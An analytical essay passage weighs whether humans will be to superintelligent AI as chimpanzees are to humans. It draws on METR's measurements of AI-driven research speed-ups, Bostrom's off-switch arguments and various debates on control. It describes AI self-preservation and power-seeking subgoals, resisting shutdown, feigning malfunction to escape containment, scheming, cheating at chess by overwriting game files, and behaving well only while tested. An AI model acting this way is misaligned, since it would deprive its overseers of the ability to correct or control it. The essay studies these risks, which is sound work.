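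Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, agents can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

The 16 minutes is compatible with OpenAI's "nearly half" of tasks lasting hours, because an agent that finishes half its long jobs can still fail one short job in five, for instance when the researcher's instructions are unclear. Naam tried to correct for bad instructions and faulty tools and got much the same answer. Part of the gap also arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap would be a delay of five doublings, or less than two years at one doubling every four months. Naam's more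 damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because the reliable length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Five months at one company is a short record, but these are the tasks that matter for judging whether AI can take over AI research.

### AI's part in AI research

Humans never redesigned their own brains. If AI systems can help to build better AI systems, they have an ability that our ancestors lacked and that Good's intelligence explosion requires.

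The most detailed outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the main result: Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) as the explanation and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80 percent.

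The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in research pace, not of all the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That is a little under two fifths of the present pace, plus whatever AI was already contributing in 2025. People still direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

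There are several reasons for caution. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by increased spending and other inputs. METR's finding about training compute only partly counters that explanation, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

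Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If they were right, the company's progress would have doubled while its researchers' output rose twelvefold, which would suggest that much of the work is still limited by something other than thinking, such as experiments that take days to run. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that minds a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fifty times. METR, however, found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

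### What AI keeps from its own experience

A nurse who makes a mistake on Monday will probably avoid it on Friday without being retrained. Current models are bad at learning from experience in this way, because training sets their internal numbers, which normally stay fixed afterwards. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out that the largest models cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. A model can pick up a new rule from a few examples within a single task, and it can write notes to use in later sessions. Notes are a real form of memory, but accumulating them isn't the same as getting better at the job.

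Farrell and Shalizi also expect these models to do poorly in unusual situations. A statistical model that does well on average gives up some accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, and it may give no sign when a case is unlike anything in its training. This suggests trouble in the kind of situation that killed Franklin's men, who also had a large library. But an AI company can collect what thousands of copies have run into and train the next model on all of it, and no human community can pool its members' experience so completely. The interval between models is therefore something like a generation, but it lasts only months.

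The table compares the lead in the ape case with AI's position as of late 2026.

| Ingredient | Humans compared with chimpanzees | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| One mind's ability to learn | Level at two and a half on tasks with objects, far ahead in copying, language and most adult skills | Broader knowledge; weaker judgement; little lasting learning between training runs; 46 percent success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI |
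| Faithful transmission | Teaching, speech and writing, where chimpanzees have only limited copying | Perfect copies of a trained model, but one copy's discoveries spread only through notes or retraining |
| Numbers | Eight billion against fewer than half a million | As many copies as people will provide chips and money for |
| Cooperation | Millions of strangers in one economy, against a single community | Fast exchange of text among many agents, mostly on goals that people set |
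| Tools and energy | Engines and power stations against sticks and stones | Software and whatever equipment people connect, on hardware that people own and run |

Humans are ahead of chimpanzees in every row, and by a wide margin in every row after the first. AI is clearly ahead of humans in one respect, the copying of a finished model, and humans still hold almost everything in the last row. How long that lasts, and what people can do with it, depends on humans being the ones who build AI. So the ape comparison doesn't describe the AI of 2026, and its defenders never said it did. They can point to the parts AI already has, a large stock of knowledge and a reliable way to hand it on, which took humans longest to acquire. Critics can point to the remaining part, finding out new things by dealing with the world, which has proved hardest to automate.

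### Steps that happen only once

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) suggests a different objection to the table. Vinding thinks the differences that matter between humans and chimpanzees are "zero-to-one" differences, which nobody can repeat. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent complicated ideas and keep developing them, and technology that each generation improves, while chimpanzees have neither. An AI could have better physics than ours and harvest more energy, but it could not go from no physics to some physics, because we already have it. The debate over one-time gains was about whether another big leap in power is likely. Vinding is more interested in whether, after such a leap, we would understand the result any better than chimpanzees understand a parliament.

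He thinks it would not, because biologists have already worked out the basics of evolution and later refinements can't match that. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have sciences of the mind. Vinding also quotes Naam, who argues that even if our descendants turned the solar system into one giant computer, we could calculate how much computing it could do over the lifetime of its star and use game theory to describe the competition between programs inside it.

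Vinding has a point about comprehension. People can reason about a superintelligence in advance, whereas gorillas could not reason about chainsaws. (He also repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which later experiments undermine, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) His account of the steps is less convincing. He says himself that early humans probably had the same potential as we do, and that the leap took place gradually, through culture, over thousands of years. A change that took thousands of years and sped up in recent centuries isn't obviously a single step, and it is hard to say when it was complete. The foragers of 20,000 years ago had language and improving tools, so they were already on the "one" side, but they would not have seen the difference between themselves and an industrial army as only a matter of degree.

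General understanding also doesn't prevent anyone from losing, as Vinding's own main example, chess, illustrates. He objects to a popular picture in which rats score 30 on a scale of intelligence, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with AI hundreds of points higher. If that were right, he reasons, the range of human skill should be narrow and the room above it vast. In chess, the opposite is true. A beginner starts at an Elo rating of around 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would have a rating of about 3,600. The best human is therefore more than 2,500 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the estimated maximum.

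Elo points translate into results by a formula. If a player is D points weaker than the opponent, the expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 100 points below an opponent can expect to score 36 percent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player 400 points below can expect 9 percent. Carlsen's gap of about 700 points to the machine gives him 1.7 percent, so in a hundred games he could hope for three or four draws and no wins. (Vinding says about 1.5 percent, which is close to what the exact gap of 718 gives.) A beginner playing Carlsen would score about one point in two million games. As Vinding says, the gap between Carlsen and a beginner is enormously bigger than the gap between the machine and Carlsen, but either is large enough to decide who wins. Carlsen would lose to the machine even though he understands chess extremely well, knows the machine's goal,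 and could explain many of its moves afterwards.

Vinding's ceiling has also held up only roughly. Volunteers at the Computer Chess Rating Lists, who play engines against one another, have rated recent versions of Stockfish somewhat above 3,600 in slower games and nearer 3,800 in fast ones. No humans play in this pool, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's. If they were, a gap of 900 points would give him an expected score of about half a percent. The top engines draw most of their games with one another from ordinary starting positions, which suggests that they are close to perfect play. Vinding may be right that not much room is left, but a small margin is enough to beat the best humans consistently.

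The chess example is more useful on timing. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two, and hardly any leading player has tried a match on equal terms since. The wide range of human skill gave people decades to watch machines improve, but the best players had about ten years between their first defeat and the end of serious competition.

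Vinding himself concludes instead that a sudden takeoff by one AI is unlikely, because human power came from networks of people and tools rather than from a single brain. He adds that this is no reason for complacency about AI.

### Power, and people who have AI too

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the comparison should be about power rather than intelligence, which they say isn't well defined across species. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the climate, so in a sense they are already "superintelligent" next to people without technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool. They therefore argue that AI should be compared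 with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

They accept that chess is an exception, because a human who teams up with a chess engine can hardly do better than play its suggested moves. They put this down to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most work. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts while people control the overall system.

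They also predict that in many fields, such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, unavoidable chance limits everybody and trained people are already near the limit. In forecasting, for example, suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. Someone who always says 70 percent will average 0.21 on such events, and someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22. Knowing the exact odds improves the score by only 0.01 because most of the error comes from chance.

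The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which an AI changes people's opinions or gets them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because the subjects lose little and people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is reasonable, but it means a fair test would have to do somebody real harm, so we may not learn the answer in a laboratory.

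The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which AI takes off within a few years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On definitions, they cite the parody Ngo mentioned about machines that can't be bigger than humans. They admit that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But they argue that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that you can't predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

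On limits, they agree that chance sets a ceiling in some fields but see no reason to find it exactly where humans happen to be. The best person in a city of a million usually outdoes the best in a village of a hundred. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the peak of forecasting. Then Philip Tetlock's research identified "superforecasters" who did better, and others later found ways of combining many forecasts that did better again. Evolution on the savannah wasn't selecting for good Brier scores. They do concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, with perhaps not much room left. (A writer who hadn't seen this reply made many of the same points a year later, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*.)

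The reply refutes a ceiling at exactly the human level, but it doesn't establish that the real ceiling is far above us. It may not need to, because a small advantage can add up. Chance decides every spin of single-zero roulette and the casino's edge is under 3 percent, yet the casino reliably wins over enough spins. An AI that was slightly better than people at forecasting could gain in the same way over millions of decisions. That depends on whether power accumulates like casino winnings, and voters or courts can intervene in ways that gamblers can't.

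The two sides also differ over how much AI can find out for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero learned chess from self-play in hours, while self-driving cars took two decades because letting a car learn by crashing is unacceptable. They argue that new knowledge about medicine or society likewise requires experiments on people, which societies won't and shouldn't allow to speed up without limit. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the machines are slow because they need far more examples than a person does, and it expects that to improve. This is a decent answer for driving, where a learner only has to acquire existing knowledge, but a weaker one for drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see whether the patients get better.

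Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mostly on the phrase "people with AI", which assumes that the AI works for the people. A human and a chess engine make a good team because the engine has no goal beyond the game. A human and a misaligned AI may not be a team at all. Narayanan and Kapoor know that capable systems could be dangerous with too much power, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing. They want to prevent those capabilities from becoming power through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and rules that give each system only the access it needs. They doubt that a person can check every decision, because the person would start approving decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor would win. The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for systems near human level, but compares using them against a superintelligence to choosing a good password when one's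 enemy is the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

Gorillas had no way to audit humans, so we can't learn from their case whether audits work. The case does offer some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's general focus on power, because roads, guns and farms decided the gorillas' fate, but it was humans, the more intelligent species, who had that power.

### Machines as institutions

Farrell and Shalizi deny that AI is a second party at all. In *AI as Social Technology* they develop a view they had worked out with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, that large models are not on the way to becoming agents with their own motives. They class the models with libraries and languages, and also with markets and bureaucracies, all of which process information by simplifying it. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, a census turns a population into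 categories, and a language model compresses a vast body of text. On this view, someone who questions a chatbot is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text.

On this view, calling AI a species, as the second species argument does, is the same kind of mistake as talking about what the market wants. Farrell and Shalizi think the great transformation that others expect from AI began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is another stage of it. They expect machines to solve some problems of human organisation, worsen others and add new ones. For instance, a ruler who replaced his officials with AI would still have to choose between goals that have no common measure, such as supplying an army and feeding civilians, however much computing power he had.

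The account fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent that spends hours on a research task and decides its own next step, which libraries don't do. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that bureaucracies do, in a sense, and that nobody thinks a ministry has a mind. The disagreement may then matter less than it seems, because controlling another's fate doesn't require a mind with a plan, as the gorillas' case showed. Farrell and Shalizi give a worse example among humans, from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

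## What changes when the weaker party builds the stronger one

Even if the capability gap becomes as wide as Bostrom fears, the relationship between people and AI would be very different from the one between chimpanzees and humans. AI developers design models and choose their aims, picking the data and scoring that shape them. They test models before release to screen out harmful ones, and run them on machines that somebody owns and pays to power. Chimpanzees had no such control over how humans developed, and they have never owned anything that humans need to live on.

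One commenter in *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 forum discussion, concludes from this that the two situations "are not closely analogous". Carlsmith makes a similar concession about a related comparison, in which people learn that aliens are on their way to Earth. He points out that in the AI case "we get to build the aliens in question".

This is a serious objection by Hesse's and Bartha's standards, because nobody was trying to make humans good for gorillas. The way humans turned out is therefore little evidence about what happens when somebody does try. Dog breeding comes closer, since people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tamer ones, and most dogs now want roughly what their owners want. But the breeders were cleverer than the dogs, so dogs aren't much of a precedent either. There seems to be no case of a weaker mind deliberately shaping the aims of a much stronger one.

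### How far makers can choose what a machine wants

Defenders of the analogy reply that people control an AI's training much better than they control the result. In older AI, programmers wrote every rule and could usually explain what each was for. Developers of current models instead run a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody writes the procedure those numbers end up carrying out. Developers choose how to score the model, but many different procedures could score well, and developers don't choose which one training finds.

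In the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) describes an AI whose goal is to make humans smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that taking control of the world and putting electrodes into people's facial muscles is more effective. Bostrom calls this a cartoon example, but it illustrates how an AI can behave well while it is weak and terribly once it is strong, even if its goal stays the same.

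Some evidence suggests that training goes wrong in smaller ways. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) mentions research in which AI systems schemed against people's objectives, and a study in which they cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. These results also support, to some extent, the view that building the AI gives people an advantage, since researchers found the problem by testing, and gorillas could never have run tests on humans. But nobody can test how an AI behaves when it really could take over, and a capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ended. People can influence the goals of a machine they build, but they will be least able to check that influence once the machine could take over.

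### Why chimpanzees never used the off switch

People often respond to such stories by saying they would just turn the machine off. Bostrom gives two answers in the talk. First, he says this is hard once people depend on a system, and asks where the off switch to the internet is. Second, he asks why the chimpanzees, or the Neanderthals, haven't "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. He mimes choking to show that humans do have an off switch, but says that a human is an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

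The comparison with chimpanzees is loose. A chimpanzee can kill a person, but killing every human would be difficult because humans live in many places and protect one another. Chimpanzees also had no warning, because when humans were few, nothing about them would have shown a chimpanzee what was coming. People, by contrast, are discussing superintelligence before it exists. They can also switch an AI off, at least while it runs only in data centres they own.

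Bostrom replies that a superintelligence might not stay contained. Human hackers regularly find bugs, and they get into isolated networks by tricking employees into handing over passwords. He also imagines an AI that pretends to malfunction so that programmers will open it up, or one that offers the design of a wonderful device with a hidden side effect. These examples don't prove that containment must fail, but they do show that an off switch depends on the people guarding it, who might be fooled. Gorillas have no equivalent of these guards.

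A machine that wants to be switched off when it is wrong would be safer than a guarded one. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues studied this as a game between a machine and its owner, and a simplified version shows when it works. Suppose the machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the owner with probability p and −10 otherwise. If the machine acts at once, the average result is 20p − 10. If it asks first, the owner can stop it, but the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time. The average is then 10p − 10e. Asking is better whenever

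e < 1 − p

so the machine should defer as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. With p at 0.6 and e at 0.1, acting at once is worth 2 and asking is worth 5. If the machine becomes 95 percent sure, acting is worth 9 and asking 8.5, and it has no reason to ask.

This is the idea behind Russell's proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. It assumes that the machine cares about the owner's interests and is only unsure what they are, so it doesn't apply to a misaligned machine. Even a well-meaning machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. People have an advantage in knowing their own wishes, which could keep e low for a long time, but that advantage is smaller when they can't understand the action.

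### Who depends on whom

Butler thought humans were safe because machines needed them for food, repairs and reproduction. AI still needs people to build chips, run power stations and replace broken parts, but it would need them less if AI systems came to manage the factories and direct robots that did the repairs.

Meanwhile, people would become more dependent on the machines. A hospital that lets software schedule its operating theatres may soon have no staff who remember how to do it by hand. This can happen without anyone seizing control, because each step saves somebody money. Chimpanzees never became dependent on humans in this way, because they never handed any of their work over to them.

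Owning an AI helps people only if courts and police will enforce their claim to it. The economist Robin Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs much as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that Hanson is too quick to assume these incentives will still protect humans if AIs have most of the hard power. Carlsmith seems right about a world where AIs already have that power. Early on, though, people can refuse to connect an AI to something or keep a manual alternative running. Gorillas had no comparable stage when refusing would have made a difference.

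### Hostility, appetite and indifference

Another difference is that an AI need not have the motives humans evolved. Humans descend from animals that competed for food, mates and territory, and those that didn't want these things left few descendants. A language model doesn't eat or reproduce, and its training rewards it for finishing tasks, so one might expect it to be content with its position.

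Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, disagrees. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that smart AI agents would very quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (quoted in Rogelberg). The reasoning is that an agent can do almost any job better if it still exists and has more resources, so it needs no survival instinct to resist being turned off. Bostrom gives the similar example of an AI that must solve a hard mathematical problem. It turns the planet into a computer to think better, and it regards people as a threat because they might stop it.

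How strongly an AI would pursue Hinton's subgoals depends on its task. An AI booking a flight needs hardly any resources and can stop once it has the ticket. Survival is also only a means to an AI's other goals, as a commenter in *Are We Their Chimps?* observes, so an AI might sacrifice itself for something it cared about more. The subgoals are most worrying in agents with large, open-ended aims, and Ngo is least sure of the claim that people will build such agents.

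Defenders have a second reply that doesn't depend on power-seeking. Most of the harm to apes came from people who had nothing against them, such as loggers and farmers, so an AI that doesn't hate humans could still be a disaster for them. But an indifferent party does harm only if it wants something the other needs, as loggers wanted trees from the forests where gorillas lived. So we need to know whether an AI's projects would compete with people for land, energy or materials, and how much they would take. Data centres already use all three, though so far people decide how many to build.

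An AI clever enough to understand people might still not care about them. Carlsmith discusses the film-maker Werner Herzog, who saw only a "half-bored interest in food" in the bears that Timothy Treadwell had filmed. Carlsmith expects AIs, unlike the bears, to understand us, perhaps better than any friend or therapist does. But the San trackers Pinker describes can tell from a few marks in the sand how tired an antelope is, and they use that knowledge to kill it.

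### What kind of fate

The claim that AI would decide our fate leaves open what that fate would be. Animals under human power have met at least four kinds of fate.

| Fate | Animal case | What the weaker party keeps | What might lead an AI to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The moa of New Zealand | Nothing | It wants what people live on and has no use for people |
| Neglect | Most plankton, and chimpanzees in forest that nobody has logged yet | Its own way of life, until someone wants the place | Its projects rarely affect people |
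| Protection | Mountain gorillas | Life and health, on terms that the protector sets | It cares about people |
| Captivity | Chimpanzees in zoos and laboratories | Life, with few choices | It finds people useful, or wants to keep them from interfering |

The weaker party has lost control in all four rows, so the numbered argument's conclusion would be true in each, but the outcomes differ greatly in value. Conditions in captivity also vary widely. In 1961 NASA sent Ham, a chimpanzee captured in Cameroon, on a test flight into space, and he later spent many years in a zoo, where visitors may have thought he was well looked after. People who fear AI usually have the first row in mind, but someone could reasonably fear the last.

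One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AI probably wouldn't destroy or enslave us. The writer expects it to cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us, because powerful creatures with different goals usually end up in one of those arrangements. Humans, for example, keep bees to pollinate crops, move away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and mostly ignore plankton.

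Creatures that could harm each other can still cooperate. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. Katja Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful work in small spaces if we could ask them to. An AI could communicate with us, so it might pay people to search for a rare orchid instead of building robots to do it.

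The writer admits that indifference can kill, as it has in the rainforests, but counts such cases as a small share of relationships between species. That share depends heavily on what we count. Nearly all species are small, numerous or hard to reach, and humans want little from them. Large animals on land that people could farm have done much worse. Humans are more like those animals than like plankton, because we take up a lot of the best land and use most of the electricity.

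Cooperation also has to keep paying. Americans had about 25 million horses and mules on their farms around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had taken over the work. Nobody disliked horses. Butler's assurance that people look after useful animals was correct, and it didn't help the horses once they stopped being useful. (People can own shares and vote, which horses couldn't, so a fall in the value of human labour needn't have the same result. That takes us back to whether ownership would hold.)

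The writer's most interesting argument is that greater capability makes every option easier, including avoidance and cooperation, so we have no reason to expect a more capable party to be more destructive. But capability doesn't affect the options equally. The writer says strong groups leave weak ones alone partly because the weak can retaliate. That reason disappears once one side can fight with almost no losses, as with the gorillas and the logging company. Greater capability may supply new reasons for restraint, such as easy access to energy elsewhere, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

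### Whether a superintelligence would feel related to us

*Are We Their Chimps?* opens with the more hopeful claim that a superintelligence would protect us because it would identify with us. Its author, who works with advanced AI, expects a capable system with very broad knowledge of the human record to see humans as its precursors, somewhat as people feel kinship with chimpanzees. It would also share memories with people through its conversations. The author reasons that since intelligent systems tend to preserve themselves, one that identified with humans would preserve them too, but accepts that this won't happen without careful design.

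The first reply is that chimpanzees "don't have a lot of rights". The author responds with the example of Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying chimpanzees and speaking up for them. The other commenter doubts that she did this because she was especially intelligent, since top mathematicians don't reliably become conservationists. The author answers that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about far more.

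The point about attention is fair, but it doesn't cover cases where two things an AI cares about conflict. People care about chimpanzees, as a commenter says, but would still trade chimpanzees' well-being and numbers for things they want more. Kinship also seems a weak protection, given how humans treat other humans, with whom they surely identify. One commenter suggests that today's language models are the chimpanzees in this analogy, and that people are more like gods whose believers no longer obey them.

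The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares about humans alone, because a mind may model others with the same machinery it uses to model itself. This might explain some human sympathy for animals. But most people who feel that sympathy eat meat, and a superintelligence with similar sympathy might treat us about as well as we treat apes.

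### Could the ants tell us what they want?

Protection is the best of the four fates, but the protector has to know what would count as good treatment. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether the weaker side could specify that treatment. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people can make a superintelligence do what they want. He then imagines that ants had managed this with humans, and writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve them. The humans must do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts, not what we think is good for ants.

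In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They are devoted, but they never develop science, so when a disease arrives they have no idea what to do. Each of the others removes one fault and brings in another:

- In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to kill them. Some ants die. No one could explain an anteater farm to an ant.
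- In the third, the humans study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they still act only as before.
- In the fourth, they may only give information. They manage to tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection.
- In the fifth, they may do anything that ants would recognise, such as leading a sick ant away. A fungicide is forbidden.
- In the sixth, they may do anything except change the anthill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep the ants safe on Earth, though the ants might have liked to see other planets in slightly different anthills.
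- In the seventh, a council works out what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light.

Several of these correspond to real proposals. The fourth resembles plans for an AI that only answers questions, and the seventh resembles Russell's idea of a machine that learns what people want. Conitzer objects to the seventh that there may be no fact about what an ant would want from relativity, because an ant that understood relativity would be very unlike an ant.

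Mountain gorillas are a less extreme case. A gorilla couldn't ask a vet to treat its pneumonia, but the vet can be fairly confident that it would rather breathe easily. It's much harder to know whether gorillas would accept daily visits from tourists in return for the money that pays for the vet. People similarly accept medicines whose chemistry they don't understand, because they understand getting well. So a weaker mind may be able to specify a good deal by naming outcomes. The memoirs would probably leave ants better off than they are now, except for the second, which shows the danger of naming outcomes carelessly.

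Conitzer admits that the comparison fails in places, because ants couldn't have aligned anybody and AI is our own creation. He also suspects that many researchers have a more modest machine in mind. It might know every subject as well as a talented person could after a lifetime's study, in which case people could still follow its reasoning with help. Or it might be far ahead of us in engineering or speed but not in everything. He finds the second more realistic than the first, which requires that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He mentions quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

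This limits the force of the memoirs. Humans have language and mathematics, and Vinding argued that we would understand a good deal about a superintelligence in advance. Our situation probably lies somewhere between the ant's and the patient's. Conitzer concludes that solving the problem really well might require solving all of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that a machine could discover. He doesn't recommend despair, because computer scientists routinely find decent answers to problems that they can't solve exactly.

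### The mother and the baby

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton told a Las Vegas conference that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. He said people should instead relate to a superintelligence as a child does to its mother, the only case he could think of in which the less clever party controls the cleverer one. He thinks developers should build AI with something like maternal instincts.

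Hinton also responds to the worry that a superintelligence would edit out its instincts. According to Zhao (2025), he said that most mothers wouldn't switch off their concern for a child even if they could and it would make life easier, because they know the child would suffer. This is a good argument, and it applies to goals in general. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has, so one that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring.

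The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have. He argues that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that its behaviour might change when its incentives did. TechCentral.ie, which reports his criticism, adds that the idea of a maternal instinct is doubtful, since pregnancy, birth and care vary so much from one woman to another. It also suggests that people turn to the analogy of a mother because they have no engineering answer to the problem of control. Thagard's point about chemistry seems weaker than the rest, because people would be safe with a machine that reliably acted as if it cared, whatever it was made of, though that reliability would be difficult to achieve.

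The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's picture at the same conference. According to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025), she said that humans must stay in control from the beginning. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, which they would lose if they depended on it as a baby depends on its mother.

The example also has a problem that concerns the subject of control more directly. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. In the terms of the table, this is protection. And the baby didn't create its mother's devotion. Natural selection did that over many millions of years, because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. So mothers are evidence that a strong mind can care stably about a weak one, but they are no evidence that the weak one can bring this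 about. (Nor are they the only model. The parasite *Toxoplasma* can make an infected rat less afraid of the smell of cats, which helps the parasite to reach a cat's gut, where it breeds.)

### Treating AI as a rival species

Hinton and Li both assume that there are two sides and that one must be in charge. Carlsmith's *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series that begins with the essay on the octopus and the bear, examines how this picture shapes people's thinking about AI. He argues that the words "tool" and "competitor" call up power and fear, and leave out the possibility that an AI is a fellow creature whose own welfare matters. He also warns that because developers train AIs to seem human, people may feel a bond where none exists.

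Hanson complains that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" and fear it for being different. He expects AIs to fit into human-shaped jobs and therefore to think roughly as humans do. He also argues that future humans will differ from us more than we suppose, as we differ from the ancient Greeks, and that we don't claim a right to control them. Carlsmith finds the first argument weak, because a machine that fits into the economy need not share human values, and because some differences, such as a neighbour's liking for murder, are reasonable to fear. The second argument troubles him more. If our descendants' values would horrify us, then the case for controlling AI is partly a case for controlling our descendants too, and he thinks people should be uneasy about how far that goes.

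The word "species" also suggests that AIs would be on the same side. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided. An AI that planned a revolt would have to recruit others, and each one it approached might report it. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side, and that if they aren't, the outcome could look much the same to us as if the AIs were united.

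The history of apes supports the second commenter to some extent, since loggers, hunters and militias never formed a coalition. The conquest of Mexico supports the first, because divisions decided who won. But the Tlaxcalans who fought beside Cortés also ended up under Spanish rule, so allying with some of the stronger party may not be enough to protect the weaker one. It is still unclear what AIs will do. METR found that agents coordinated without permission, which shows that they can act together, but not that they would do so because they are all AIs.

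Carlsmith suggests that people already have some experience with the problem of how parties with different values can share power. Tolerance, property and respect for boundaries developed partly to let people live beside others whose values they disliked. He thinks these norms could have practical benefits in conflicts between humans and AIs, though he doubts they are enough to secure a good future. They would help most with an AI that is strong enough to matter but still has something to lose from a fight. Such an AI might accept a bargain, but it would have less reason to if it expected people to shut it down at the first opportunity.
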